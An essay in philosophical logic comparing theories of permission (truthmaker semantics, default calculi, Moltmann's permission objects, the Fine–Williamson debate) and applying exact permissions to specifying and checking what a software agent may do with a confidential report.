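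The wallet derivation fails for a different reason. Free choice applies only to disjunctions that come from the code's own permissions, and "ask and steal, or ask and not steal" comes from logic instead.

The calculus can still derive too many permissions. Its rule for "and" combines two permitted sentences into one. From "you may have gin or whiskey" we can infer permission for each drink, and then permission for both, unless an obligation rules that out. The same steps let us infer that the person with the bill may both work and relax.

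Ross's inference also remains valid unless the particular case is blocked. The paper blocks cases by attaching a list of barred conclusions to a norm. For the duty to mail a letter, it bars "mail or destroy". The paper defines a bar as blocking the listed sentence and whatever follows from it in classical logic. Ross's original sentence, "mail or burn", does not follow from "mail or destroy", so whoever writes the list would have to bar it separately, and "mail or shred" as well.

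The approach is more useful for exceptions that someone can foresee. For example, a rule against eating with one's fingers can lapse when the meal is asparagus, but doing so is then allowed only as an exception to a norm that usually applies. The Mīmāṃsā school of Sanskrit philosophy held that permissions always concern less desirable actions, and that we can't define permission in terms of obligation. *Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions* (Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi, 2025) contrasts this view with the standard one, which treats permission as the dual of obligation.

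Input/output logic, which derives duties and permissions from conditional rules, offers a more general way to block Ross's inference. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* studies weak and strong permission in this framework. One of its systems does not close conclusions under entailment and requires them to pass a consistency check, so it needs no separate rule to block "mail or burn".

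### Adding topics to possible worlds

Topic-sensitive logics keep possible worlds but also give each sentence a topic. The topic of a compound sentence combines the topics of its parts, and negating a sentence doesn't change its topic. In a topic-sensitive logic of permission, we could replace one sentence with another only if they are true in the same worlds and have the same topic.

This blocks the wallet derivation, because "ask and steal, or ask and not steal" is partly about wallets and "ask the way" is not. Ross's inference also fails if we require the conclusion to introduce no new topic, since burning is not part of the topic of "post the letter".

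But topics are too coarse for Albert's dinner. Suppose we add free choice:

1. P(T or Z). (Assumption: Albert may have tiramisu or zabaglione.)
2. "T or Z" is true in the same worlds as "(T or Z) or (T and Z)", and the two have the same topic.
3. P((T or Z) or (T and Z)). (From 1 and 2, by replacement within a topic.)
4. P(T and Z). (From 3, by free choice.)

The inference permits Albert to have both desserts, although the host offered only one. Exact truthmakers block line 3 because having both desserts exactly carries out the longer sentence but not the shorter one. A topic identifies what a permission is about, but Albert also needs to know which acts on that topic the permission allows.

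The same argument works for any combination of acts that the permission mentions. For example, permission to "ask the way or take the wallet to the police" also implies permission to do both. That may be harmless, but it follows whether or not the person who wrote the permission meant to allow it.

### Permissions as objects

Other theories of permission can also use truthmakers. In *An Object-Based Truthmaker Semantics for Modals*, Moltmann (2018) holds that permissions, like sentences, have exact truthmakers. On this view, a permission is an object that is usually created by an act of permitting and can outlast that act. Acts that make use of the permission are its satisfiers. "John is permitted to leave" means that there is a permission and that "John to leave" specifies its satisfiers.

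Unlike an obligation, a permission of this kind has satisfiers but no violators, since nobody does wrong by declining an offer. Moltmann finds signs of such objects in ordinary language, where we speak of taking up part of an offer and of two people making the same offer. English also separates two kinds of permission. "Mary has permission to leave" suggests that somebody granted it, whereas "Mary is permitted to leave" may mean only that she has no duty to stay.

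Whether free choice holds depends on how closely the sentence has to match the object. Suppose the object's satisfiers must be exactly the acts that carry out the sentence. Then the host's offer is a permission with two satisfiers, tiramisu and zabaglione, so it is a different object from a permission to have tiramisu, which has only one. Free choice then requires a further rule, such as that whoever has a permission also has a permission for each of its satisfiers. On this reading, the unwanted conjunction and Ross's inference both fail because their conclusions specify different satisfiers from their premises.

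The main advantage of Moltmann's objects is that we can count them. A code of conduct could not record that the Slave had two reasons to work when the Master's birthday fell on a Friday. With objects, there are two obligations, and the Master can cancel one and leave the other. The drawback is that this approach needs many objects and rules for when one permission creates another.

### What makes a possibility true

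Exact truthmakers do not produce free choice by themselves. It fails if we use Kim's clause for possibility as a clause for permission, because a state then needs to allow only one way of doing A or B. Ross's inference holds, because a state that allows posting allows one way to "post or burn". The unwanted conjunction still does not follow, since a state can allow asking the way without allowing asking and stealing. Standard deontic logic gives the same results, as we should expect, because Kim designed his semantics to match the usual modal logics. Fine instead requires every way of doing A or B to be allowed, as do Anglberger, Faroldi and Korbmacher.

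Kim's clause for necessity, which requires a ban on every exact way for A to be false, is more useful for permission. Different ways may need different bans, so Kim chooses one banning state for each and fuses these states. In his example, a norm against carrying guns bans killing with a gun, and a norm against killing the innocent bans killing with a knife. The fusion of these norms bans both acts, and it can't include a norm that bans neither.

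We can use this construction for permission. For each way of doing A, we choose an act that permits it, and the fusion of those acts makes PA true. Free choice holds because every way of doing A must have a permitting act. This also excludes irrelevant acts, such as the manager's theft from the till, which the 2016 clause counted as part of what lets her staff go home.

Someone who needs to trace and withdraw individual permissions therefore has good reason to combine truthmakers with Moltmann's objects or the terms of justification logic, which record who granted what. Truthmakers then determine which acts each grant covers. Linear logic is the natural choice when what matters most is how many times a permission can be used. The default calculus suits a code with many known exceptions, but only the prohibitions listed in the code narrow its permissions.

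In the table, "holds" means that the inference is valid for permission.

| Approach | Free choice | Unwanted conjunction | Ross's inference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact truthmakers with "every" | Holds | Fails | Fails | Someone has to say exactly which acts carry out each instruction |
| Justification logic | Only as an added axiom | Depends on which axioms have reasons | Depends on which axioms have reasons | Harmless rewordings need reasons too |
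| Enriched meanings | Holds | Fails | Fails | Choice depends on the word "or" |
| Changes to preferences | Holds | Fails | Fails | Cannot permit what is currently forbidden |
| Linear logic | Holds | Fails | Fails | Harmless extras count against an act |
| Default calculus | Holds for options that pass the check | Fails | Holds unless barred | An offer of either can become permission for both |
| Topics with free choice added | Holds | Fails for new topics | Fails for new topics | An offer of either becomes permission for both |
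| Permissions as objects, matched exactly | Needs a further rule | Fails | Fails | Needs rules for when one permission creates another |
| States that allow one truthmaker | Fails | Fails | Holds | Does not tell people which options they have |

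## Judging whether exactness asks too much

Exact truthmakers give the right inferences only if someone can say exactly which acts carry out each instruction. Elgin argues that this is impossible for some instructions, because real acts don't always divide into relevant and irrelevant parts. Timothy Williamson thinks that theories like Fine's posit differences between equivalent sentences where none exist.

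### One button, two liquids

In Elgin's example, Jill tells Jack to fill one beaker with red liquid and one with blue. The room contains two empty beakers and a jug of blue, but no jug of red. There is also a button that fills one beaker with red, half-fills the other with blue, and does nothing else. Jack presses it and then tops up the half-full beaker from the jug.

1. Jack has complied with the command. (If Jill asked him when he was going to comply, it would be an odd question.)
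2. If he has complied, he did it by pressing and pouring. (Neither is enough alone, and he did nothing else that could count.)
3. Under Fine's clause for "and", pressing and pouring complies only if it is the fusion of an act that exactly complies with "fill one beaker with red" and one that exactly complies with "fill one beaker with blue".
4. It is not. (The press adds blue, which is irrelevant to the red command, and leaves the blue command half done. The pouring only finishes the blue. The two together do too much for either command.)
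5. So Fine's clause wrongly implies that Jack has not complied.

Elgin's last example doesn't depend on "and". Suppose Jill says only "Fill a beaker with red", and Jack presses the button. He has done what she asked, but his act includes some blue, and Elgin sees no part of it that concerns the red alone. Jack has therefore complied without performing any act that exactly complies. This is a problem for any exact semantics of commands, whatever its clauses for the connectives.

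Elgin says in a footnote that such cases also affect deontic logic, but he leaves the details aside. They are a serious problem for permission. If the act space contains only what Jack can do in that room, no act exactly complies with "fill a beaker with red". Fine's clause permits an instruction if *every* exactly complying act is part of an ideal course, so this instruction is permitted by default, even if the code forbids touching the button. No act exactly complies with "fill a beaker with red and smash the other one" either, so the unwanted conjunction is again permitted. The 2016 clause of Anglberger, Faroldi and Korbmacher also applies to every exactly complying act, and has the same result.

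We could require at least one complying act, but then no code could permit Jack to fill a beaker with red. Free choice would also fail for some instructions, as it does when we use the same requirement to exclude impossible acts.

Adding an act that is unavailable in the room, such as pouring red from a jug, doesn't help either. "You may fill a beaker with red" would then permit something Jack can't do, without settling whether he may do the one thing he can do.

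### Dividing the press into smaller acts

One reply is that the press has parts after all. Let r be filling one beaker with red, h half-filling the other with blue, and k topping it up from the jug. The press is r + h, and Jack's whole performance is r + h + k. Grouping makes no difference in a fusion, so the performance is also r + (h + k), where r exactly complies with "fill a beaker with red" and h + k with the blue command. By Fine's clause for "and", the performance then exactly complies with the conjunction of the two commands, which is the right answer.

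Elgin denies that the press divides in this way but doesn't argue the point at length. The fact that Jack can't perform r without h in this room doesn't settle whether r is part of what he does. Philosophers of action disagree about whether someone who turns on a light and a fan with one switch does two things or one thing with two effects. A theorist who needs an act space can reasonably choose the first description.

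Suppose the code requires Jack to keep the second beaker empty, an act we can call e, and its only ideal course is r + e. Since r is part of that course, Jack may fill a beaker with red, and the permission covers nothing else. But he can use it only by pressing the button, which breaks the rule about the second beaker, and the permission includes no information about this.

The writer can avoid this by listing only courses that Jack can carry out with the equipment he has. This excludes the course r + e, so "you may fill a beaker with red" is true only if some ideal course contains both r and h. An effect that Jack can't avoid is then permitted only when the code accepts it. But the writer has to know what the button does.

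### Counting unavoidable effects as part of the act

The other reply keeps the press whole and loosens the requirement. An act would comply with a simple instruction if it carries out the instruction and has no irrelevant part that the agent could leave out. Compound instructions would follow the usual clauses. Jack can't leave the blue out of the press, so the press complies with "fill a beaker with red". Pressing and pouring together comply with "fill a beaker with blue", because the beaker is not full without both. Repeating the press makes no difference, so fusing it with the press and the pouring gives just the press and the pouring, and the clause for "and" works again.

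A permission to fill a beaker with red now also covers the blue. This is harmless in a report of what the code allows, since the report is true only if the whole press, including the blue, is part of an ideal course. Granting a permission is riskier. Suppose filling beakers is forbidden, and Jill, who has never read the manual, tells Jack that he may fill one with red. Under the update rule for codes, her permission adds a course that includes every part of the press. If the button also drained a tank upstairs, she would have permitted that too. With the finer acts, she would have permitted only r, and her permission would not settle whether Jack may drain the tank.

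It is also unclear what "unavoidable" means once somebody brings in a jug of red. Jack still can't press the button without adding blue, but he can now fill a beaker with red without pressing it. There are two options:

- The press still counts as a way of filling a beaker with red. If the code forbids the blue, "you may fill a beaker with red" is then false, although Jack could use the jug.
- The press stops counting when a cleaner way is available. The permission is then true, but if someone takes the jug away, the same words cover the press instead.

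Finer acts are the better choice for permissions because the mistakes they lead to do less harm. If Jack can't use a permission, he has to ask Jill a question, but if a permission covers too much, she may lose the tank.

Sometimes the writer can avoid the choice by naming the means instead of the result. Pressing the button exactly complies with "You may press the button", whether or not that act has smaller parts. This helps only if the writer knows what the button does and is willing to let Jack cause all of those effects. Most permissions name results, and most ordinary acts, including those of software agents, have effects that nobody mentioned.

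### Is picking a card a third act?

We also need to decide how specific an act should be. In the second part of *Compliance and Command*, Fine raises this with the example of someone told to pick a card, who can pick a red one or a black one. Is picking a card a third act besides these two?

The answer affects what is permitted. Suppose any such unspecific act is part of picking a red card and part of picking a black one. If a conjurer's code has a single ideal course, picking a red card, then "you may pick a card" should intuitively be false, because a volunteer who took it at face value might pick a black one. If the conjurer instead follows the 2016 approach and lists two permitted acts, picking a red card and picking a black card, the sentence should be true.

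| Acts that exactly comply with "pick a card" | Only ideal course: pick a red card | List: pick a red card, pick a black card |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a red card, picking a black card | False | True |
| Just picking a card | True | False |
| All three | False | False |

Only the first row gives the right answer in both cases. The second row is the most dangerous under a code, because the volunteer is told that she may pick a card on the grounds that picking a red one includes picking a card, and the choice of colour is then no longer hers. Fine included "every" in his clause to prevent this.

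It is therefore safer to leave out the unspecific act unless something depends on it. For instance, if the pack is face down, "draw a card without looking" is a separate act, which a conjurer could permit while forbidding the volunteer to choose a colour.

Describing acts in too much detail also causes trouble. A volunteer can pick a card quickly or so slowly that the audience leaves. If every act in the space had a definite speed, permission to pick a card would require even the slowest pick to be acceptable. Exactness could remove a separate part of an act, such as stealing a wallet while asking the way, but speed is not a separate part. So the writer has to choose a level of detail, and two people who choose different levels can get different permissions from the same words.

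### Fine and Williamson in Oxford

In *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism*, Fine and Williamson (2026) disagreed about whether necessarily equivalent sentences can differ in content. The Oxford Socratic Society hosted the debate on 3 March.

Fine granted, for the sake of argument, that two facts are the same if they obtain in the same possible worlds. But he denied that sentences true in the same worlds must correspond to the same facts. "It's rainy or windy" might correspond to a single fact, its being rainy or windy. Or it might correspond to two, the fact that it's rainy and the fact that it's windy, either of which could make it true. On the second view, the sentence can differ from an equivalent one in which facts it corresponds to, even given what Fine granted.

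Fine's example closely resembled the wallet derivation. Johnny, who may have ice cream, replaces "ice cream" with "ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" and concludes that he may have the chocolate too. Fine blocks the replacement because the second description has an extra way of being true. He admitted there is an argument on the other side.

Williamson defended the possible-worlds framework as simple, well understood and known to be consistent. He warned against mistaking differences between words for differences in the world. For example, "furze" and "gorse" are synonyms, yet "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds true and "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds false. Since the two sentences mean the same thing, at least one of these judgements must be wrong. Williamson thinks we judge "A because B" by asking whether B would be a good answer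 to "why A?", a rule of thumb that usually works but is sensitive to wording.

He did not apply this to Johnny, but one could. Perhaps we judge "you may have gin or whiskey" by whether it would be a good answer to "what may I drink?". It would be a bad answer if the whiskey were forbidden, so we call it false, although it is only unhelpful. Johnny's mistake would then be to rely on free choice, and we could keep replacement of equivalents. This is close to the view that free choice is an implicature, and it is no more helpful to someone who has to act on the permission.

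Fine replied that projecting language onto the world means confusing how something is said with what is said, and that his ice cream sentences need not involve that confusion. He suggested checking by talking about the things directly. In the furze case, the apparent difference disappears when we talk about the plant without relying on either name. But a difference remains when we name Johnny's acts, because one description lists only having ice cream, while the other also lists having ice cream with chocolate. This reply seems right for permissions, since Johnny eats something different in the second case whatever we call it.

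Williamson's other criticism was that the idea of making a sentence true works in only a few easy cases, such as "or", "and" and "there is a pen on the table". Explaining what makes it true that there are no dragons is much harder. One answer Fine offered is a long list of facts, each that a particular thing is not a dragon, together with the fact that nothing else exists. Williamson objected that this last fact is also negative, so it needs the same kind of explanation.

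Instructions can raise the same problem. A guard told to let no visitor into the archive may turn away six people, but the guard has complied only if no seventh got in. Fine's general answer was that he is doing semantics, not metaphysics, and that what we count as a truthmaker depends partly on context. Most people count being white as one truthmaker, while someone who cares about shades might distinguish several whites. Similarly, the archive could treat "keep visitors out" as a single simple act. That avoids the problem, but then the semantics doesn't explain how the guard complies by dealing with each visitor, which is the sort of loss Williamson had in mind.

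### The charge of overfitting

Williamson calls the underlying mistake overfitting. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he explains that scientists overfit when they complicate a model, often by adding parameters, to match their data more closely. Some of the data are usually wrong, so the model fits the errors and predicts new cases badly. He thinks philosophers do this when they treat every apparent counterexample as a reason for a more complicated theory.

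He objects specifically to truthmaker semantics' use of two lists, one of what makes a sentence true and one of what makes it false. If the lists can vary independently, the theory has an extra degree of freedom. If a language teacher told you exactly what would make a simple sentence true, it would be unreasonable to complain that she had explained only half its meaning.

Fine (2026), in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, accepts that the problem is real and notes that he had raised a related one himself. He proposes deriving the second list from the first for simple sentences, using a relation of exact exclusion. A patch's being red exactly excludes its being green, but its being red and round does not, because the shape is irrelevant. If a simple sentence has several truthmakers, we choose a state that exactly excludes each one, a separate choice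 for each truthmaker, and the fusion of the chosen states makes the sentence false. For example, if "have a dessert" is a simple instruction that Albert can carry out by having tiramisu or zabaglione, he contravenes it by declining both. The host then needs to list only the desserts, provided the act space specifies which acts exclude which.

Fine expects the objection that exclusion is just another parameter. He compares it to the speed of light, a constant that nobody may adjust to save a theory. He argues that possible-worlds semantics also needs something similar, because it has to fix which worlds are possible, and that affects which sentences are necessary and which are negations of each other.

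Williamson answers that a constant can be fixed and still unknown. Physicists who believed in tiny curled-up dimensions of space could keep adding more of them to explain awkward results, even though the true number never changes. He concedes that overfitting comes in degrees and that truthmaker semantics is far from the worst case, but concludes that its successes have not clearly justified giving up the simpler framework.

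Even with exclusion, two compound sentences can have the same truthmakers and different falsemakers, like the two instructions about taking a coat and going by bus or train. Fine thinks this is to be expected, since how a sentence is true and how it is false are separate questions. But Williamson has a point, and the literature on permission supports him. The faulty replacement rule in the 2016 axioms didn't account for this difference in falsemakers, which made it possible to derive a permission for Albert to have a second dessert.

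Added complexity in one part of a theory can also simplify another. In the Oxford debate, Fine gave the example "if it's drafty, then if you're feeling cold, shut the door". He wanted to attach conditions to conditional commands in this way, and also to reduce every command to a choice among plans for what to do in each situation. According to him, truthmaker semantics allows both and a classical approach does not. Williamson doubted that commands need plans. He would read "if" as the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second false. "If it's drafty, then if you're cold" is then equivalent to "if it's drafty and you're cold". This handles Fine's example without any new semantics, but it doesn't block the reasoning that leads Johnny to the chocolate.

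### What a designer can stipulate

When a student asked what difference the dispute makes, Fine and Williamson agreed that useful applications would count strongly in favour of the hyperintensional approach. Someone can write permissions without settling the dispute or taking a view on the nature of facts. For example, a café can print "soup" and "soup with bread" on separate lines of a menu.

The same goes for a formal notation. A designer can stipulate the lists of acts, the usual clauses for compound instructions and Fine's clause for P. This uses only ordinary set theory, so an intensionalist can accept it. Williamson has no objection to languages that refer to their own expressions, and he agrees that replacing a quoted word with a synonym can change a sentence's truth value. He could therefore read P as describing a relation between a written instruction and a code. On this reading,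 "have ice cream" and "have ice cream, or have ice cream and chocolate" are two entries with different lists, and this leaves open whether reality contains two facts.

The designer can't claim on this basis that P captures the English word "may", or that deontic words in general are hyperintensional, as Faroldi holds. Those claims depend on whether our judgements about such words are reliable, which matters much less to the case for using exact permissions as a notation.

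Elgin's objection is harder to dismiss. A designer can stipulate that only r complies with "fill a beaker with red", but the button will still half-fill the other beaker with blue. The definition determines what Jill has permitted, but someone still has to find out what Jack will do when he uses the permission.

A practical version of Williamson's warning also applies even under stipulation. Suppose that after every mishap the designer divides another act or removes one from a list, until the code gives the right answer about everything that has already gone wrong. The code may still fail on the next button. Fine's defence of exclusion as a constant works only if the designer settles which acts there are, and which exclude which, before looking at the resulting permissions.

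## Writing and testing a permission for an AI agent

The designer of a software agent can stipulate its acts more easily than a host can stipulate a guest's, because the agent may have only a fixed set of functions to call. Suppose Nadia uses such an agent to look after a confidential report. It can do six things:

- r: read the report
- e: email a summary to the project team
- p: post a summary on the company's internal website
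- b: back up the report
- d: delete the report
- g: give a contractor access to the report

The agent can do any selection of these or none of them, which makes 64 combinations.

### Forty-eight acts or two

Nadia tells the agent, "You may send the summary." She uses "send" to mean email or post. Sixteen of the combinations include neither, so the agent sends the summary in the other 48.

On the open reading of permission, her sentence is true only if all 48 combinations are acceptable. But 36 of them also include deleting the report or giving the contractor access. In standard deontic logic, a single acceptable combination makes the sentence true, and the agent can't tell from the permission which combination is acceptable.

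If contents are exact and "or" gets the non-inclusive clause, the permission covers only two acts, e and p. Emailing the summary and deleting the report is a different act, e + d, and would need its own permission.

### Five steps

To specify permissions of this kind, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. List the atomic acts, including any omissions that matter.
2. Assign to each simple instruction the acts that exactly carry it out and the acts that exactly contravene it.
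3. Choose the rule for P: either a list of permitted acts or a code of ideal courses.
4. Decide what the agent does about acts that no permission covers.
5. Test which further permissions follow, and repeat the tests after every change.

For the first step, Anglberger and colleagues leave open how to tell atomic acts from complex ones. They say their theory needs only some way to tell concrete acts apart, and function calls can provide that.

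Omissions are easy to forget. None of the six acts prevents deletion, so none exactly carries out "do not delete the report". The instruction is therefore permitted by default, as with Jack's beakers, even when "and give the contractor access" is added.

The designer should therefore add an act of keeping the report, k. Pairing each of the six acts with an omission would give twelve atomic acts and 4,096 combinations, 729 of which never include both an act and its omission. It is simpler to add an omission only when some instruction contains "not", and to reject any instruction that no act carries out.

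For the third step, suppose Nadia is happy for the agent to read the report, to send a summary by one route, and to archive the report by backing it up and deleting it. The designer could write either of these:

- **List:** r, e, p, k, b + d
- **Code:** r + e + k, r + p + k, r + b + d

The list permits five acts. The code permits 18 of the 128 combinations of the seven acts, counting the null act, because Fine's clause permits every part of an ideal course. One of the 18 is deleting the report without backing it up, so the agent needs a separate duty to make the backup.

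With so few acts, a program can print everything permitted, and Nadia can read all 18 lines. Reading the full list is a better check than any set of tests, but it soon becomes impractical because each new atomic act doubles the number of combinations.

### Acts that nobody listed

The safest policy for this agent is to refuse any act it has no permission for, and to ask Nadia when a refusal stops its work. Ciabattoni and colleagues also have the agent refuse by default, but their implicit permissions would allow too much here.

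Suppose their list contains only "email or post the summary" and all 64 combinations are possible. The 48 in which the agent emails or posts the summary are equally good, and better than the other 16. Anything that happens in at least one of the 48 is implicitly permitted, including emailing the summary and deleting the report.

The designer can add "do not delete the report" and "do not give the contractor access" to the list. That leaves 12 best combinations, and deletion and access are no longer implicitly permitted. But the designer has to think of every act to exclude, whereas an exact list excludes everything it does not mention.

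Ciabattoni and colleagues also prove that a listed permission holds in any circumstances compatible with it. If sending the summary is on the list, the agent may still send it after giving the contractor access. A conditional entry such as "If there is a backup, delete the report" is narrower. It gives an implicit permission to delete the report given a backup, but not in every circumstance where backup and deletion are both possible.

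Their logic does have an advantage for automated agents. They give a decision procedure for it and show that reasoning in it belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size.

### Running the tests

The table shows which inferences hold for Nadia's agent. "Valid" means the inference always holds under that rule, and "blocked" means it can fail.

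| Test | From permission to ... | To permission to ... | Open reading | List | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option | send | email | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Adding a disjunct | send | send or give access | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Adding a conjunct | send | send and delete | Valid | Blocked | Blocked |
| Rewording | send | send and delete, or send and not delete | Valid | Blocked | Blocked |
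| Taking a part | back up and delete | delete | Blocked | Blocked | Valid |
| Combining | email; post | email and post | Valid | Blocked | Blocked |
| Nesting | let the contractor read | let the contractor read, and delete | Valid | Valid unless repaired | Cannot be stated |

The exact contents explain the results for the list and the code. "Send or give access" has three complying acts, and neither specification permits one of them, g. "Send and delete" has two, e + d and p + d, and neither specification permits them. The reworded instruction has those two acts along with e + k and p + k. The code permits the two that keep the report, but permitting the instruction also requires permitting the two that delete it. "Email and post" has only e + p, which is not on the list or part of any course.

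As with the archivist, the two specifications differ on whether permission for a course of action also covers each part of it on its own. If the agent will look up single permissions instead of following whole courses of action, Nadia needs the list.

Blocking an inference can also block something useful. An agent that has to write the summary needs to both read the report and email the summary, but the list does not permit this because r + e is not on it. The designer can add r + e and r + p. The code already permits both combinations.

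The nesting test has the same result as the case of the manager who emptied the till. Suppose the contractor's reading is an eighth act that only g permits. Then 128 of the 256 combinations contain g, and under the 2016 clause, "the agent may let the contractor read the report" is true only if Nadia permits all 128.

The repair suggested earlier reduces the 128 to g alone. Obligations to permit don't have this problem. "The agent must let the contractor read the report" requires only that one granting act be among the required acts.

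### Permission to ensure and permission to admit

So far, the outcome of an act has depended only on the agent. But if the agent gives the contractor access, whether the report stays confidential depends on the contractor. Shi distinguishes actions that *ensure* an outcome, whatever anyone else does, from actions that *admit* of it, which leave it possible.

In Shi's example, a city permits a new factory on a river to dump any amount of a pollutant "as long as the fish is not killed". A factory upstream can dump up to 60 grams a day, and the fish die if the two together dump more than 100. If the permission covers every amount the fish could survive, the new factory may dump up to 100 grams. If it covers only amounts they are certain to survive, the limit is 40.

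A strong permission of this kind covers every action that meets the description, while a weak one means only that some permitted action meets it. If a contract obliges the factory to dump at least 30 grams, 35 grams is a permitted amount that ensures the fish survive. If the contract requires at least 50, no permitted amount ensures their survival, though some still leave it possible.

Formally, a transition system specifies which actions each agent can take in each state, which of these are permitted (always at least one), and which states can follow when everyone has acted. Shi then defines four operators:

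- **Strong permission to ensure A:** every action of the agent that ensures A is permitted.
- **Strong permission to admit A:** every action of the agent that admits of A is permitted.
- **Weak permission to ensure A:** at least one permitted action ensures A.
- **Weak permission to admit A:** at least one permitted action admits of A.

With a single agent and a deterministic system, ensuring and admitting are the same. Shi proves that, in general, none of the four operators can be defined from the others, so a designer has to decide which one an instruction means. Shi also gives a complete set of axioms and translates the operators into two established logics of agency.

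Shi's model-checking algorithm finds the states where a formula is true in time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the system (its total number of states, actions and possible transitions). This is efficient if the system is small. But if every combination of atomic acts counts as a separate action, 30 atomic acts give more than a billion actions in each state.

Nadia might say, "You may do anything that keeps the report confidential." Giving the contractor access is compatible with confidentiality but doesn't ensure it, so whether the agent may do it depends on which strong permission she means. Both strong permissions have a serious flaw, however, because they allow the agent to delete every copy of the report, which ensures that it stays confidential.

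The unwanted conjunction is valid for both strong operators, because an action that ensures A and B also ensures A, and an action that admits of A and B together also admits of A. Free choice holds for similar reasons, but its converse fails for strong permission to ensure. For example, a message queue might either email or post the summary, depending on network traffic. Adding the summary to the queue ensures that the agent emails or posts it, but doesn't ensure either one in particular. Nadia can therefore permit every action that ensures an email and every action that ensures a post without permitting the agent to use the queue.

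Exact truthmakers could remove the flaw if the designer listed the acts that carry out "keep the report confidential" and left out deletion. The designer would still need Shi's distinction to say whether those acts must ensure confidentiality or only allow for it.

### Norms for planners and learning agents

Several recent systems add norms to agents that plan or learn. None of the systems described here gives its permissions exact truthmakers.

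*Rights and Practical Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Dong, Doder and colleagues, 2023) represents an agent by a database of beliefs and intentions. Under "optimal revision", the database rejects any new intention that would lead to a violation, such as a doctor's plan to ignore a patient who has a right to her test results. A less strict rule accepts such an intention, since one may need to reason about what should happen after a violation.

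*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) treats norms as guard rails on plans. A plan is an ordered list of actions with preconditions, all of which must be true for the plan to run. The designer can add the precondition that the agent does not infer a normative belief, for example that deleting the report is impermissible. Norms can stop a plan but never motivate one, which lets the system reduce obligations to permissions.

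If the precondition checks only for a belief that an act is impermissible, an act that no norm mentions will go ahead. A designer could instead require every act in the plan to be on Nadia's list. Exact permissions would fit naturally here, since the planner already has to identify which actions a plan contains.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) deals with reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The reward defines the agent's task, and obligations, permissions and prohibitions constrain how the agent pursues it. These constraints come from a stit logic, a logic of what agents "see to it that" happens. The logic describes behaviour in a language for probabilities over branching futures, so existing model-checking methods can help determine an agent's obligations. This suits an agent that can't be certain what its acts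 will lead to, a case that Nadia's list doesn't cover.

Permission plays a smaller part in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), whose logic also represents beliefs (hence "doxastic"). The agent chooses the decision with the lowest weighted total of norm violations. For example, one norm may require a car to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches, and another may require it to stay put because of a cyclist. If both are present, the car has to violate one norm, so it violates the one with the lower weight.

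The norms in this optimisation problem are all obligations and prohibitions. An act that no norm addresses violates nothing, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. If Nadia forgot to mention the contractor, her agent could give the contractor access without violating any norm. With an exact list of permitted acts, the same omission would make giving access unavailable to the agent.

When norms conflict, *A logic for default deontic reasoning* uses a credulous consequence relation, meaning that a conclusion follows if at least one acceptable way of combining the norms supports it. The paper argues that a sceptical approach would rule out too many obligations. But I think an agent should be sceptical about a permission to delete the only copy of a file, and require every acceptable combination to support that permission.

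### Who decides what counts as sending

Nadia meant "send" to cover emailing or posting, but the semantics doesn't determine which actions count as sending. The designer might also include giving the contractor access, or might leave out posting a summary because they consider it publishing.

Suppose someone mistakenly adds g to the content of "send". If the list of permitted acts stays the same, "You may send the summary" becomes false, because one way of sending is not permitted, and the agent loses a permission it should have had. But if Nadia uses the sentence to grant a new permission, and the system adds every act in its content to the list, the same mistake lets the contractor in.

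Legal and social theorists distinguish regulative norms, which require or permit conduct, from constitutive norms, which determine what an act counts as in a given context. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norm-following agents, uses both kinds. Truthmaker semantics needs the same distinction, because the lists of complying acts only determine which acts count as complying, and the operator P is what permits them.

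If the agent can revise the lists of complying acts, it can change what it may do without editing the permissions. The designer should therefore fix those lists in advance and keep them outside the agent's control.

### Effects that come with the act

Emailing a summary also leaves a copy on a mail server. If the designer treats storing that copy as a separate act, s, the agent always performs e + s, which is not on the list, so a strict checker would refuse every email. The designer can either add e + s to the list or count storing the copy as part of e. The same choice came up with Elgin's button, but for most software functions the designer can at least consult documentation.

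Undocumented effects are worse. Suppose the mail server also forwards messages to an outside address. If no letter in the specification stands for forwarding, the checker receives only e and approves the action. The agent would pass every test in the table, because the tests compare combinations of acts that somebody has already listed.

Someone therefore has to observe what the functions do when they run and add new acts to the specification where necessary. Each addition may change the list of permitted acts, so the designer has to run the tests again.

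### One permitted act after another

The agent emails the summary on Monday and posts it on Tuesday. Each act is on the list, but together they amount to e + p, which Nadia has not permitted. A checker that tests only the next act will miss this.

A checker could instead consider everything the agent has done so far, but with the original list it would stop the agent from emailing a summary after reading the report, because r + e is missing. The code works better. Before each act, the checker tests whether the acts so far, together with the new one, are still part of an ideal course. After reading the report, the agent may email a summary, but it may not then post one.

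The code still ignores order, as fusions do, so the checker would let the agent delete the report before backing it up.

*Normative Properties of Sequential Actions* (Ju and Nygren, 2023) develops a logic for such cases. Ju and Nygren observe that people may drive and then drink, but not drink and then drive. They also quote an example from Bales and Benn in which a father may give each of his twin daughters any amount of pocket money up to £10. If he gives one daughter £1 and the other £10, the pair of gifts is unfair, although neither gift is wrong by itself.

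In this semantics, an action is a set of paths, which are finite sequences of states. For each past path, the model specifies which future paths are legal and which are illegal. B is permitted after A if every way of doing B is legal after every way of doing A. Free choice therefore holds. A path can be neither legal nor illegal unless the designer adds a condition that rules this out.

The basic logic does not connect permission for a sequence with permission for its steps, but a designer can add principles such as these:

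- If the agent may do A and then B, it may do A, provided that B is always possible afterwards.
- If the agent may do A and then B, it may do B after A.
- If the agent may do A, and may do B after A, it may do A and then B.

Suppose the permission is "back up the report and then delete it". By the first two principles, the agent may back up the report, and may delete it after backing it up. It does not follow that the agent may delete the report first. Nadia wants this result, but the list didn't give it to her because it permitted neither step on its own, and the code didn't because it permitted each step on its own.

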